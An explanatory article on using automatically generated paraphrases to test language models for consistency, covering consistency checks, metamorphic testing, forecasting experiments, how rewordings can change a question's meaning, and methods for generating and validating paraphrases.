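# Automatically generated paraphrases as consistency tests, and the risk that they change the meaning

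## Paraphrase tests and the assumption behind them

In a paraphrase test, a tester asks a language model the same question in several wordings and compares the answers. If the answers differ, the tester records a fault in the model. The method is useful for questions with no answer key because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Another language model usually writes the wordings because it can produce thousands of them quickly and cheaply. The test relies on the assumption that all the wordings have the same meaning. If they don't, a model can answer each one correctly and still look inconsistent.

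### Why test for consistency at all

Testers usually give a language model questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. This method does not work when the right answer is unknown or disputed. Nobody can check a forecast about 2035 until then, human players cannot reliably judge individual moves by a chess program that beats all of them, and lawyers disagree about verdicts. For such cases, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) argued in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that even if testers cannot tell whether either of two answers is right, they can often tell that the two cannot both be right.

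Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance under one wording of a question and a 60% chance under another. The correct forecast is the same for both wordings, so at least one of the model's forecasts is wrong. At least one must be off by 15 points or more, because no number is less than 15 points from both 30 and 60. In general, if two answers differ by d, at least one of them has an error of at least d/2.

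If a model answers two paraphrases differently, at least one answer is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which one or how to correct it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two election questions. A model puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and the chance that she wins by at least 5% at 50%. Anyone who wins by 5% has also won by 1%, so the forecasts conflict. Setting both to 45% removes the conflict. If the correct values are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

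### The rule in formal terms

Fluri and colleagues state the idea as a rule about a model f, which turns an input x into an output f(x). The tester chooses a condition P on the inputs, one that a human can verify, and a condition Q on the outputs. The two must fit together: whenever P holds for some inputs, Q must hold for the correct answers to them, whether or not anyone knows those answers. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

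P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Suppose P holds for certain inputs, but the model's outputs for them break Q. The correct answers satisfy Q, so the model is wrong on at least one of these inputs. One such case shows that the model is inconsistent, but for most conditions it is hard to prove that no such case exists.

A *test tuple* is a set of inputs for which the tester claims that P holds, and the rule as a whole is a *consistency check*. Many checks fit this form. For example, the probabilities that an event happens and that it does not happen must add up to one, and a forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for 2040 must not be slower than the forecast for 2030. For paraphrases, P is the condition that x₁, x₂ and the rest are all versions of the same question, and Q is the condition that the answers are all the same, or in practice within some tolerance of each other.

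The proof requires P to be true. It is not enough that the tester believes P or that the paraphrasing program was instructed to preserve the meaning. If x₂ differs slightly in meaning from x₁, the rule's condition is false, and a model that answers the two inputs differently has not broken the rule. A rewording that changes the meaning is an *invalid paraphrase*, and the formula does not distinguish it from a valid one.

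### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. In their terms, a *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a program has passed a test, and many programs have no practical oracle. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed a way around this in a 1998 technical report, later posted online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). They took a test that the program had apparently passed and used it to build new tests, which were meant to find errors the first test had missed.

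Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes the procedure as engineers now use it. The tester takes a *source input*, transforms it in a known way into a *follow-up input*, runs the program on both, and checks whether the outputs have the expected relation. His example is a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 48,613 can still check that −48,613 gives the same result. The tester can use the same relation to check any number of inputs without labelled answers.

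In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define a *metamorphic relation* as a necessary property that links two or more inputs and their outputs. Because a correct program must have this property, a violation indicates a fault even when nobody has established what the output should have been. Fluri and colleagues count their own rule as an instance of metamorphic testing. Their contribution is to apply it to questions whose answers are beyond human reach, not merely expensive to collect.

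A necessary property is harder to guarantee when the inputs are language. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. The source input is "The movie is good", the follow-up input is "The movie is excellent", and the label should stay the same. But "excellent" is higher praise than "good", so a program that awarded one to five stars could rightly give the second sentence more stars, and the pair would not be a valid test of that program. Terragni lists paraphrasing among the simple and general relations for language models, and warns that a paraphrase can unintentionally change the meaning.

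### A mirrored chess position and a reworded question

A consistency test in chess can avoid the risk that a paraphrase changes the meaning. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They took 400,000 positions from master-level games and swapped the two sides, giving White's pieces to Black and Black's to White, and changed nothing else about the game. The swap cannot change the position's value for the player to move, but Leela's two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases and by more than 0.25 in about 0.01%, or about 40 positions.

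Each of those 40 positions shows a fault in Leela, because the rules of chess guarantee that the mirrored position is worth the same. Only a bug in the program that does the mirroring could make a pair invalid, and checking its code once covers all 400,000 positions.

Some relations in chess hold only approximately. Another test compared Leela's rating of a position with its rating after the move that Leela rated strongest. The rating should hardly change, but a little uncertainty disappears with each move, so even a faultless program would show small differences. In this case, the size of the harmless differences could be estimated as roughly one divided by the number of half-moves left in the game, and the test did not count differences of that size as failures.

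No rule of English guarantees that a reworded question keeps its meaning. "Fall below 50%" and "drop under 50%" may not mean the same thing in every sentence, and nobody has a formula for how much a slightly wrong word should change the answer. The original and the paraphrase should get the same answer if the rewriter preserved the meaning. The tester has to check this for each paraphrase, because success on one question gives little evidence about the next.

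### The forecasting experiment of 2023

Fluri and colleagues ran a paraphrase test of this kind on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They drew 104 questions from Autocast, a collection of questions about future events, had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each, and removed invalid paraphrases by hand. Both questions in one pair from the paper are about whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below half by 2035. They also reworded facts in human-rights cases to test a different model.

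The model under test saw each wording separately. It had to weigh reasons for and against before giving a probability, and a worked example in the prompt showed it how. Because OpenAI's models varied somewhat from run to run even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, the authors asked each question three times and took the median answer. At temperature 0.5 they asked six times. The measure of violation was the gap between the highest and the lowest forecast that a model gave for the wordings of one question:

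maxᵢ f(xᵢ) − minᵢ f(xᵢ).

They called a gap above 0.2 a strong violation. By the arithmetic given earlier, such a gap means that at least one forecast is off by more than 10 percentage points if the wordings are equivalent.

| Model | Temperature | Questions with a gap above 0.2 | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 30.8% | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 22.1% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 12.5% | 0.13 |
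| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 14.4% | 0.13 |

At temperature 0, 32 of the 104 questions produced a strong violation in GPT-3.5-turbo and 13 in GPT-4. Both models tended to answer in multiples of 5%, but this rounding can produce a gap of at most 0.05, which is too small to explain a gap of 0.2.

Chance was a more serious rival explanation, so the authors ran a control in which they gave the model the same wording four times, instead of four different wordings, and changed nothing else. Strong violations appeared in only 6% of these tests, against around 30% with paraphrases, so they concluded that randomness accounts for less than 20% of the strong violations. They published histograms for this control only for GPT-3.5-turbo. Chance could explain a different share for GPT-4, whose rate of strong violations was much lower to begin with.

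The control uses four copies of the same sentence, so it accounts for chance variation but doesn't test whether the paraphrases keep the original meaning. Paraphrasing changes the wording, and any invalid paraphrase that passed the hand check also changes the question. The remaining four fifths of the strong violations therefore combine the model's sensitivity to wording with the effects of whatever errors the rewriter made and the hand check missed. Separating the two would require a control in which the wording changes and the meaning certainly does not, which is what the paraphrases were supposed to provide. The measure is also sensitive to single errors. It takes a maximum over all the wordings, which depends on the two most extreme forecasts, so one bad paraphrase is enough to make a question count as a strong violation even if the model treats the other wordings alike.

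A smaller experiment in the same paper leaves a similar ambiguity. The authors told the models to reduce each question to a short standard version and then answer that. If all the wordings of a question led to the same standard version, the answers should have become more consistent. Instead, strong violations rose from 30.8% to 37.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 12.5% to 14.4% for GPT-4. The authors say this happened partly because the models did not arrive at the same standard version each time and partly, they presume, because the longer instructions confused them. But a model could arrive at different versions either because it read carelessly or because it read carefully and the wordings did not quite mean the same thing.

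### What later work found

Both models are now of historical interest, and so is the measure. Two of the three authors returned to the subject a year later: Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, objected that most of the 2023 measures were linear. A linear measure treats the step from 50% to 60% like the step from 1% to 11%, although the second makes a remote possibility eleven times as likely. They replaced it with the profit that a trader could be sure of making by betting against the model's conflicting forecasts. For two wordings with forecasts p and q the profit works out as

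V = −2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

V is zero when p and q are equal. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, V is about 0.01, which the authors chose as the threshold for a failed check. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.11, V is about 0.057.

By this standard o1-mini, a model OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, failed between 53% and 61% of the paraphrase checks, depending on the set of questions and which of two measures the authors used. These figures do not show that models had become worse since GPT-4, because the new threshold counts a gap of 0.1 in the middle of the scale as a failure, while the old one counted only gaps of 0.2 or more. A language model also rejected the invalid tuples, whereas in 2023 the authors had rejected them by hand, so the share of invalid paraphrases may have changed too.

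More recent evidence is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), an analysis of language models as forecasters, rates most of the models it covers as already reliable when the prompt varies. It judges them by calibration, which means that about 70% of the events to which a model gives a 70% probability should happen. Calibration is measured over the whole set of forecasts, so it can stay the same if changes in single forecasts cancel out. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that pattern in accuracy when they tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with answer keys. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points under paraphrase. Yet in the worst case, 23% of the questions changed between right and wrong when the answer to the original wording was compared with the majority answer over all the wordings. Stability on average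 is therefore weak evidence of stability on any given question.

Faghih and colleagues screened their paraphrases for equivalence before using them. They criticise earlier studies for often skipping this step, which leaves it unclear whether the model or "meaning drift" in the paraphrases caused the inconsistency. Their result is therefore better evidence that models are sensitive to wording and not just to changes in meaning. However, none of their 13 models is among the strongest of 2026, and the evidence for a newer model is indirect. Yuan and colleagues asked a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, for the probabilities of events and their opposites. Each pair should add up to one, but the mean squared deviation was 0.047, a typical miss of about 0.2. That is a large inconsistency, but their checks cover negations, lists of exclusive outcomes and nested events,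 not paraphrases.

### Sound tests and complete tests

A *reported violation* is any test tuple on which the model's outputs break the consistency rule, whatever the reason, including an error in the test itself.

A *false violation* is a reported violation that is not the model's fault. A tuple that Fluri and colleagues print to illustrate the paraphrase check could produce one. The original question is whether armed conflicts between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050. Two of the paraphrases use "fatalities" and lives lost, but the third uses "casualties", which in military usage includes the wounded. If a conflict left 30 dead and 90 wounded, the answer to the original question would be no and the answer to the third paraphrase would be yes. A model would therefore be right to give the third paraphrase a higher probability, but the test would count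 the difference as a violation.

A *missed violation* is a real inconsistency that the test does not report. A model may answer 30% to three wordings of a question when it would have answered 70% to a fourth that nobody thought of. A tolerance also causes missed violations. Under the 2023 threshold, a model that moved from 30% to 45% on a valid paraphrase passed.

A test is *sound* if every violation it reports is a real fault. Asking the same question four times in identical words is a sound test, because only the model can cause the answers to differ. A test is *complete* if it reports every real fault, and no paraphrase test is complete. For example, Paleka and colleagues mention a forecaster that answers 50% to every question, which never contradicts itself on a paraphrase but is almost always wrong.

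The word-for-word test is sound because it leaves the wording unchanged, so it cannot reveal that a model depends on wording. The more freely a rewriter alters the sentence, the more of these faults the test can find, but the more invalid paraphrases it will include. Fluri and colleagues put soundness first and built their checks on relations that should always hold, accepting that they would find fewer faults. They did not claim that their paraphrase test was fully sound. They wrote that they had checked the generated tuples by hand but might have overlooked some that a reader could plausibly take to describe different events. The "casualties" question suggests that this caution was justified.

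They also expected the choice to become harder. As models improve, real inconsistencies become rarer, and a test that uses only the safest rewordings may find none. Testers may then have to loosen the soundness requirement to catch the remaining inconsistencies, and someone has to discard the false findings. They proposed humans or trustworthy models for this. Humans are slow, and in 2023 they had probably let at least one doubtful tuple through. A model would have to recognise when two different wordings mean the same thing, and the test is meant to detect difficulty with that same task in the model under examination.

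## Deciding when two wordings ask the same question

The person or model checking the paraphrases needs a more precise criterion than "the same meaning", because two sentences can mean the same thing for one purpose but not for another. Someone skimming the news may not care whether a report says "deaths" or "casualties", but a forecaster has to. An *equivalence standard* is the tester's stated criterion for counting two wordings as the same question.

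The tester should write the standard before generating any paraphrases, because the instructions to the rewriter and all later checks depend on it. Writing it first also keeps the model's answers from influencing which pairs the tester accepts. A tester who has already seen the answers can dismiss an inconsistency by calling the pair invalid, or count one against the model by accepting a doubtful pair.

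### Most paraphrases are approximate

Linguistics does not supply a ready-made standard. Logicians require paraphrases to have exactly the same meaning, but linguists mostly accept approximate sameness, as Bhagat and Hovy (2013) explain in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, and some deny that two different expressions ever mean exactly the same. Bhagat and Hovy adopt the approximate sense and count "their buses might accommodate 40 students each" as a paraphrase of "their buses seat 40 students each", although "might" leaves open whether the students fit.

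They list 25 operations that produce paraphrases in this sense. Some are harmless in a consistency test, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Others change what has to be true:

- "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" becomes "Google bought YouTube".
- "Google must buy YouTube" also becomes "Google bought YouTube".
- "At least 23" soldiers killed becomes "about 25".
- "This weekend" becomes "this Saturday".

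Readers often accept such changes. Two annotators judged ten sentence pairs for nearly every type of change, and on average they accepted 95% of the approximate numbers, 80% of the changes of modality (words such as "must" and "might") and 70% of the implications, such as the "in talks" example. These percentages are rough because ten pairs is a small sample. Still, a tester who asks people or models for "paraphrases" without further instruction will probably get some that contain these changes. Bhagat and Hovy conclude that which kinds of paraphrase are useful probably depends on the application.

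In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Instructions on Paraphrase Generation*, Vahtola, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write new sentence pairs for the same 25 operations. Four annotators accepted 84.7% of the pairs as paraphrases on average. Because some of the operations change tense, modality or number, an accepted pair can still be invalid in a forecasting test. The annotators also graded each pair on a four-point scale that separates full paraphrases from "paraphrases in some contexts". A consistency test needs full paraphrases or a prompt that supplies the right context.

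### Changes that alter the answer

A checker can test a rewording by looking for a situation in which it and the original question have different correct answers. One such situation is enough to show that the two are not strictly equivalent. The table gives an invented example of each of the most important changes. A presupposition is something a question takes for granted.

| Change | Original | Rewording | Situation in which the answers differ |
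|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Will the drug reduce deaths among patients over 65? | Will the drug reduce deaths among patients? | Deaths fall among the over-65s and rise by more among younger patients. |
| Quantity | Will the flood kill at least 100 people? | Will the flood kill more than 100 people? | Exactly 100 people die. |
| Date | Will the bridge open before 2030? | Will the bridge open by the end of 2030? | The bridge opens in June 2030. |
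| Modality | Will the government raise fuel tax in 2027? | Will the government have to raise fuel tax in 2027? | The government raises the tax by choice. |
| Presupposition | Will the bank raise interest rates in May? | Will the bank continue to raise interest rates in May? | The bank raises rates in May for the first time. |
| Dropped condition | If the strike goes ahead, will the port close? | Will the port close? | The union calls off the strike, and a storm closes the port. |

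These changes do not all do the same damage. For two yes/no questions A and B, the correct probabilities can differ by no more than the probability that the answers differ:

|P(A) − P(B)| ≤ P(A and B have different answers).

A flood is very unlikely to kill exactly 100 people, so "at least 100" and "more than 100" should get almost the same forecast. But if the strike is unlikely, dropping that condition can change the forecast for the port from near certainty to a remote possibility. The formula sets no useful limit in this case because a conditional question has no answer when its condition fails.

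### Four standards

*Bidirectional entailment* means that each of two texts follows from the other. A question is neither true nor false, so the tester applies this criterion to the answers. Two yes/no questions pass if they have the same answer in every possible situation, as do "Did Ana sell the car to Ben?" and "Did Ben buy the car from Ana?" A harder pair is "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", which Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, considers approximately equivalent in many settings because the listener can tell which animal the speaker means. Strictly, only the first sentence entails the second, since the owner of a healthy chihuahua may also have a sick labrador. Software can estimate whether one text entails another, but the tester still has to decide whether entailment is the right criterion.

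Questions with identical wording can still ask different things. For example, two forecasting sites may both ask "Will inflation exceed 3% in 2027?", while one uses the yearly average and the other uses the December figure. The sentences entail each other, but the questions can have different outcomes, so they fail the standard of having the same resolution criteria.

A looser standard for factual questions is that both wordings have the *same correct answer*. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "In which city does the Australian parliament sit?" both have the answer Canberra. They fail bidirectional entailment because a country can put its parliament outside its capital, as the Netherlands does. A model that gives two different cities is wrong at least once, so the test does find errors. But the model may have learned one fact and not the other, so the different answers don't show that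 it is sensitive to wording. The standard is also too loose for forecasts. An unlikely event and a nearly certain one may both happen, which gives the two questions the same correct answer although they deserved very different probabilities.

*Same resolution criteria* is the natural standard for forecasts. Resolution criteria are the rules that settle a forecasting question, including the source of the figures, the deadline, and what counts in borderline cases. Two wordings pass if the same rules settle both in the same way. Suppose the rules define a recession as two consecutive quarters of shrinking output. Then "Will the country enter a recession in 2027?" and "Will the country's output shrink for two consecutive quarters in 2027?" pass. Without that rule they fail bidirectional entailment, because economists also use other definitions of a recession. The prompt therefore has to include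 the rules along with each wording. Fluri and colleagues did not give their models such rules, so the models had to guess them.

*Same task required* applies to instructions, which often have no single correct answer. Two instructions pass if every output that fulfils one also fulfils the other. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) studies models that grade other models' answers, and it includes two versions of one grading instruction. One contains the question "Is the response understandable?", and the other has the grader decide whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Most people would say that the grader has the same job in both cases, and Subasic and colleagues hold that the two versions have the same content and differ only in emphasis. Yet a response can be understandable on a second reading without being easy to comprehend, so the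 pair fails bidirectional entailment. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that the longer version may make a reader stricter. That is enough to change a yes/no grade on a borderline response.

### Reading the banana question closely

Fluri and colleagues offer these two questions as a pair that should get the same forecast:

- "Will the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports fall below 50% by 2035?"
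- "Before 2035, will the Cavendish's contribution to worldwide banana exports drop under 50%?"

Most readers would accept that the two wordings ask the same question, but two careful readers could disagree. The clearest difference is the date. "Before 2035" ends on 31 December 2034. "By 2035" can mean the same, but it can also include 2035, just as "by Friday" usually includes Friday. If the share first drops below half during 2035, a reader who includes that year answers yes to one question and no to the other.

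Wordings can also differ in whether they refer to a period or a moment. "Before 2035, will it drop" covers any drop in the years until then, while "Will it fall below 50% by 2035" can refer to the share at the deadline. If disease cuts the share to 48% in 2029 and it recovers to 60% by 2034, the answer to the "before" question is yes, but the answer to the "by" question could be no.

Read literally, "global exports" covers all goods, from oil to cars, and Cavendish bananas are a tiny part of that. Most readers will assume the question means banana exports, because a share can fall below 50% only if it starts above 50%. The paraphrase includes the word "banana", so a literal-minded reader would treat the two questions as entirely different.

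Finally, the share could be by weight or by value in either wording, though "contribution" suggests money slightly more than "share" does. If other varieties sell at higher prices, the Cavendish share by value will fall below half before its share by weight does.

These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.2 between forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance that the share first drops below half in 2035, the difference in dates justifies a gap of 0.03. Only the literal reading of "global exports", or an unusually large chance of a temporary dip, would justify a much larger gap. The "casualties" paraphrase is more serious because a conflict may wound many more people than it kills.

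### A correct rewording that fails the question

A paraphrase can keep the original meaning and still not fit the text around it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) examines multiple-choice tests that score a model by the probability it assigns to the exact words of each answer option. This scoring penalises a model that would give the right answer in different words. In the paper's method, ParaEval, another model paraphrases all the options, and each option is scored by its most probable wording. ParaEval paraphrases answers rather than questions, but it raises the same problem of deciding whether two wordings are equivalent.

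When fluent speakers among the authors checked a small sample, both English annotators objected to one paraphrase, in a question about which two terms describe weather. It changed the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The two phrases are equivalent on their own, since they name the same quantities, but the question calls for terms and the new version is a description. The option was wrong in both versions because erosion is not weather, but after the change a test taker could reject it for its form without knowing anything about weather.

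In another of their published examples, by contrast, the paraphrase seems to have made a wrong option easier to defend. "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations" became "Genes can skip generations", and people often say, correctly, that traits can skip a generation. A small model that had chosen the right option switched to the reworded one. Janeiro and colleagues take the switch as a sign that the original wording had favoured the right answer, but the change of meaning could also explain it.

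A checker should compare complete prompts, including the question, the options and any instructions about the answer's format. Some questions are about a word itself, such as how many letters it has or what rhymes with it, and replacing that word with even a perfect synonym can change the answer.

### Ambiguous originals

An original question can have more than one reading. Wahle gives the example of "We met at the club", which means the same as "We met at the nightclub" only if the speaker didn't mean a sports club. Similarly, if "Will the club close in 2027?" is rewritten as "Will the nightclub close in 2027?", the paraphrase keeps only one of the original's possible readings.

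A sensible forecaster might then give two different answers. If it considers the two readings equally likely, and puts the chance of closure at 80% for the nightclub and 20% for the sports club, a reasonable forecast for the original is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

The probability is 50% for the original question and 80% for the paraphrase. This 30-point gap would count as a strong violation under the 2023 threshold, although the forecaster has made no mistake.

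Ambiguity is hard to preserve in a paraphrase because every new word may favour one reading. It is safer for the tester to first rewrite the original so that it has only one sensible interpretation, then use this *reference wording* for all comparisons. If nobody knows which reading the author intended, the tester can pick one or drop the question. A tester who wants to study how models handle ambiguity can keep the original, but should not count the resulting differences as violations of a paraphrase check.

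### Chains of paraphrases

A rewriter can produce many versions by paraphrasing the original, then paraphrasing the result, and so on. If every step preserves the meaning exactly, the last version is equivalent to the original, but a series of approximate paraphrases can end in a sentence that is not even an approximate paraphrase of the original. For example, Bhagat and Hovy's list of paraphrases pairs "Google bought YouTube" with both "Google must buy YouTube" and "Google is in talks to buy YouTube", but few people would call the last two paraphrases of each other.

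The drift has a simple upper limit. Let d(x, y) be the probability that questions x and y have different correct answers. If x and z have different answers, then y must differ from at least one of them. It follows that

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

If a tester accepts a difference of up to 0.05 at each step in a chain of paraphrases, five steps can add up to a difference of 0.25 from the original. That is enough for a strong violation, even though every neighbouring pair would have passed the check.

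Comparing each wording with the original prevents this accumulation, even if the rewriter worked from an earlier paraphrase. Each wording then stays within 0.05 of the original, so any two are within 0.10 of each other. The 0.10 limit matters for the 2023 measure because the highest and lowest forecasts may both come from paraphrases.

### Similar texts and identical tasks

Subasic and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each grading prompt and checked their equivalence in two ways. People reviewed the versions, and the researchers then computed an *embedding similarity*. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity score averaged 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, above the common threshold of 0.80 for high similarity. The versions shared relatively few words, with an average overlap of 0.38.

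Subasic and colleagues also asked three annotators to rate whether the two prompts in each pair required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which is high but doesn't show that the tasks were identical. Nearly all pairs could have looked slightly different, or three quarters could have looked identical and most of the rest unrelated. The annotators agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81), and Subasic and colleagues read this as a shared perception of equivalence. But alpha can be that high only if the ratings vary between pairs, so the annotators probably also agreed that some pairs were less equivalent than others.

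The two scores measure different things, so 0.93 neither confirms nor contradicts 76. Embedding similarity mainly reflects subject matter and phrasing. The instructions "accept the response if it is understandable" and "accept the response if it is easy to understand" have nearly the same content, but the second is stricter.

Embedding similarity also failed to predict whether the models gave the same grades under two prompts (correlation −0.11, not statistically significant). Subasic and colleagues conclude that the models react to surface features and not only to meaning. However, nearly all the similarities lay between 0.92 and 0.95, which weakens the evidence because so narrow a range leaves little room for a correlation. Small differences in the task, which an embedding may miss, could also have affected the grades. Comparing the models' agreement with the human task ratings would be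 more informative.

Their best evidence that the prompts were equivalent comes from a further study, in which ten people graded responses using the different versions. The graders' agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models reached 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. When it varied, they fell to 0.24 according to the text of the paper, or 0.40 on average in its breakdown by type of grading. People given the same varied prompts were much more consistent than the models, so changes of task are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

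### A written standard for one question

For the banana question, a tester could use this reference wording: "Will Cavendish bananas make up less than 50% of the world's banana exports, by weight, in any calendar year from 2027 to 2034?" The standard would then be as follows.

- Standard: same resolution criteria. A rewording passes if it has the same correct answer as the reference wording for every possible set of export figures.
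- Rules shown to the model: every prompt names the same source for the figures. One year below 50% is enough for a yes, even if the share recovers later.
- What must stay the same: Cavendish bananas as a share of all banana exports worldwide, measured by weight; a share below 50%, so that exactly 50% does not count; and the years 2027 to 2034, including both.
- What may change: word order, active or passive voice, and exact synonyms, such as "under half" for "less than 50%".
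- What the rewriter may not add: a cause, a condition, or a word such as "must" or "might".
- Comparison: the checker compares each rewording with the reference wording, never with another rewording, and rejects it if a single possible set of figures would give different answers. Doubtful cases also fail.
- Example that passes: "In at least one calendar year from 2027 through 2034, will Cavendish account for under half of global banana exports by weight?"
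- Example that fails: "Will Cavendish bananas lose their majority of world banana exports by 2035?" A share of exactly 50% is no longer a majority, "by 2035" leaves the last year open, and the wording does not specify weight.

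## Generating the paraphrases

Methods for generating paraphrases differ mainly in how much of a sentence they can change. Templates and word substitution leave most of the wording fixed, while a language model given an open-ended instruction may rewrite the whole sentence.

### Hand-written templates

A person writes two or more sentence patterns with gaps, and a program fills each pattern with the same values. "Will [country] have more than [number] inhabitants in [year]?" and "In [year], will the population of [country] exceed [number]?" give a pair for every country, number and year. Writing the patterns takes time, but the program can then generate pairs with almost no further work, and checking the patterns once is enough for nearly all of them. The exceptions are pairs where the values give the two patterns different meanings. "Who leads [country]?" and "Who is the president of [country]?"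 match for the United States but not for Germany, where the chancellor leads the government. The same error occurs for every other country whose president doesn't lead the government.

Templates work best when the questions come from structured data. For example, *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) tests models on simulated folders of research data. A program builds each question from a template and computes the right answer from the data. One question asks for the median of the variable "residual_glucose" in the rows where "temp" is 35 and four other conditions hold. This wording is exact but unnatural for a biologist, so Bentham and Srikumar also had language models reword the questions. Templates are little use for questions that people wrote one at a time, such as most forecasting questions, because each would need its own templates.

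### Word substitution

Word substitution replaces single words and keeps the sentence structure. A program can take synonyms from a dictionary with very little computation, but it may pick the wrong sense of a word, for example by replacing "bank" with "shore" in a sentence about loans.

Language models choose better synonyms, though not always good ones. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, told GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to replace only verbs and adjectives. In one result, two people "interviewing an engineering candidate for a software company" became two people "discussing with an engineering hopeful for a software organization", which no longer clearly describes a job interview. The model had also replaced nouns, against its instructions. When only prepositions could change, "the family with young kids" became "the family for young kids". The typical error is a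 near-synonym that is broader, narrower or stronger than the original word, like "casualties" for "deaths".

### Back-translation

A translation program can paraphrase the question by translating it into another language and then back into English. Each paraphrase requires two translations, and using more languages can add variety.

Back-translation loses meaning where the other language lacks a distinction that English makes. German uses "bis" for both "by" and "until", so "Will the mine be closed by 2035?" can come back as "Will the mine be closed until 2035?" Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so the program may choose the wrong one when translating back into English. Russian has no articles, so a question about whether "a minister" will resign may come back as one about "the minister".

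### Open prompting

The tester gives a language model the question and asks for rewordings. One request can return five rewordings, so the method is practical even for thousands of questions, and the results usually read well. The model may reorder clauses, merge sentences or explain a term, and any of the meaning changes in the earlier table can occur. It may also settle an ambiguity or add a helpful fact.

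Subasic and colleagues found six recurring kinds of change in the grading prompts that Claude 3 Opus reworded for them, including changes to the grader's assigned role, the context provided and the requested output. Changes to the requested output need particular care because they can change the task.

### Named transformations

A tester can restrict the paraphrasing model further by naming one operation, such as changing active sentences to passive. If the tested model then gives inconsistent answers, the tester knows what kind of change was made. This requires a separate prompt for each operation, usually with examples.

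The model may not carry out the requested operation. In the study by Vahtola and colleagues, annotators accepted most of GPT-4's sentence pairs as paraphrases but found the requested operation in only 69.6% of them. GPT-4 was good at local changes such as substituting synonyms. For harder operations it often made a simpler change instead, and adding up to ten examples to the prompt brought no consistent improvement on three of the hardest. Carrying out an operation can also introduce errors. When asked to remove repetition, GPT-4 shortened "The cat chased the mouse and the dog chased the squirrel" to "The cat chased the mouse and the dog did, too", which means that the dog chased the mouse.

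Chataigner and colleagues built a framework called AUGMENT around named transformations. They applied it to BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether models rely on stereotypes, and reworded only the short scene before each question. Annotators reviewed the paraphrases of 120 scenes and accepted one only if it passed three checks:

- The model had made the requested change and no other.
- The meaning was the same.
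- A real user might plausibly have written the sentence.

| Transformation | Accepted, GPT-4o | Accepted, DeepSeek-V3 | Rejected for meaning, GPT-4o | Rejected for meaning, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 84.9% | 65.2% | 0% | 1% |
| Synonyms | 84.3% | 71.0% | 7% | 13% |
| Active or passive voice | 76.3% | 74.4% | 1% | 3% |
| Formal style | 91.9% | 88.7% | 1% | 4% |
| African American English | 63.6% | 80.3% | 1% | 1% |

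The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of each error among the rejected paraphrases. They matter most for a consistency test, because a stilted paraphrase can still keep the question's meaning. Many of the rejected dialect paraphrases, for instance, had changed too little. Both columns are minimums, because each rejected paraphrase received only one label, and the label for a broken instruction took priority over the one for a changed meaning. When GPT-4o changed the voice of the longer scenes, it often left out large parts, which changes the meaning however the paraphrase was labelled.

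Chataigner and colleagues then used automatic filters to select paraphrases for all of BBQ, and kept the original scene when none passed. Nine open models, the newest from early 2025, were mostly less accurate or more variable on the reworded scenes. The filters let through some invalid paraphrases, which may account for part of this effect.

### What a generation prompt has to prevent

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues used one short prompt to generate all their paraphrases. They don't explain each instruction, but the errors they probably had in mind are easy to name.

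| Instruction | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the text five times and preserve its meaning | Any change of meaning |
| Avoid negations | An added "not" that reverses the question |
| Keep a question in question form | A statement, or an answer, in place of the question |
| Complete a sentence fragment in a natural way | Broken grammar when the original is only half a sentence |
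| Make each paraphrase unique | The same rewording several times |
| Number the paraphrases and start each on a new line | A program that splits the reply in the wrong place |

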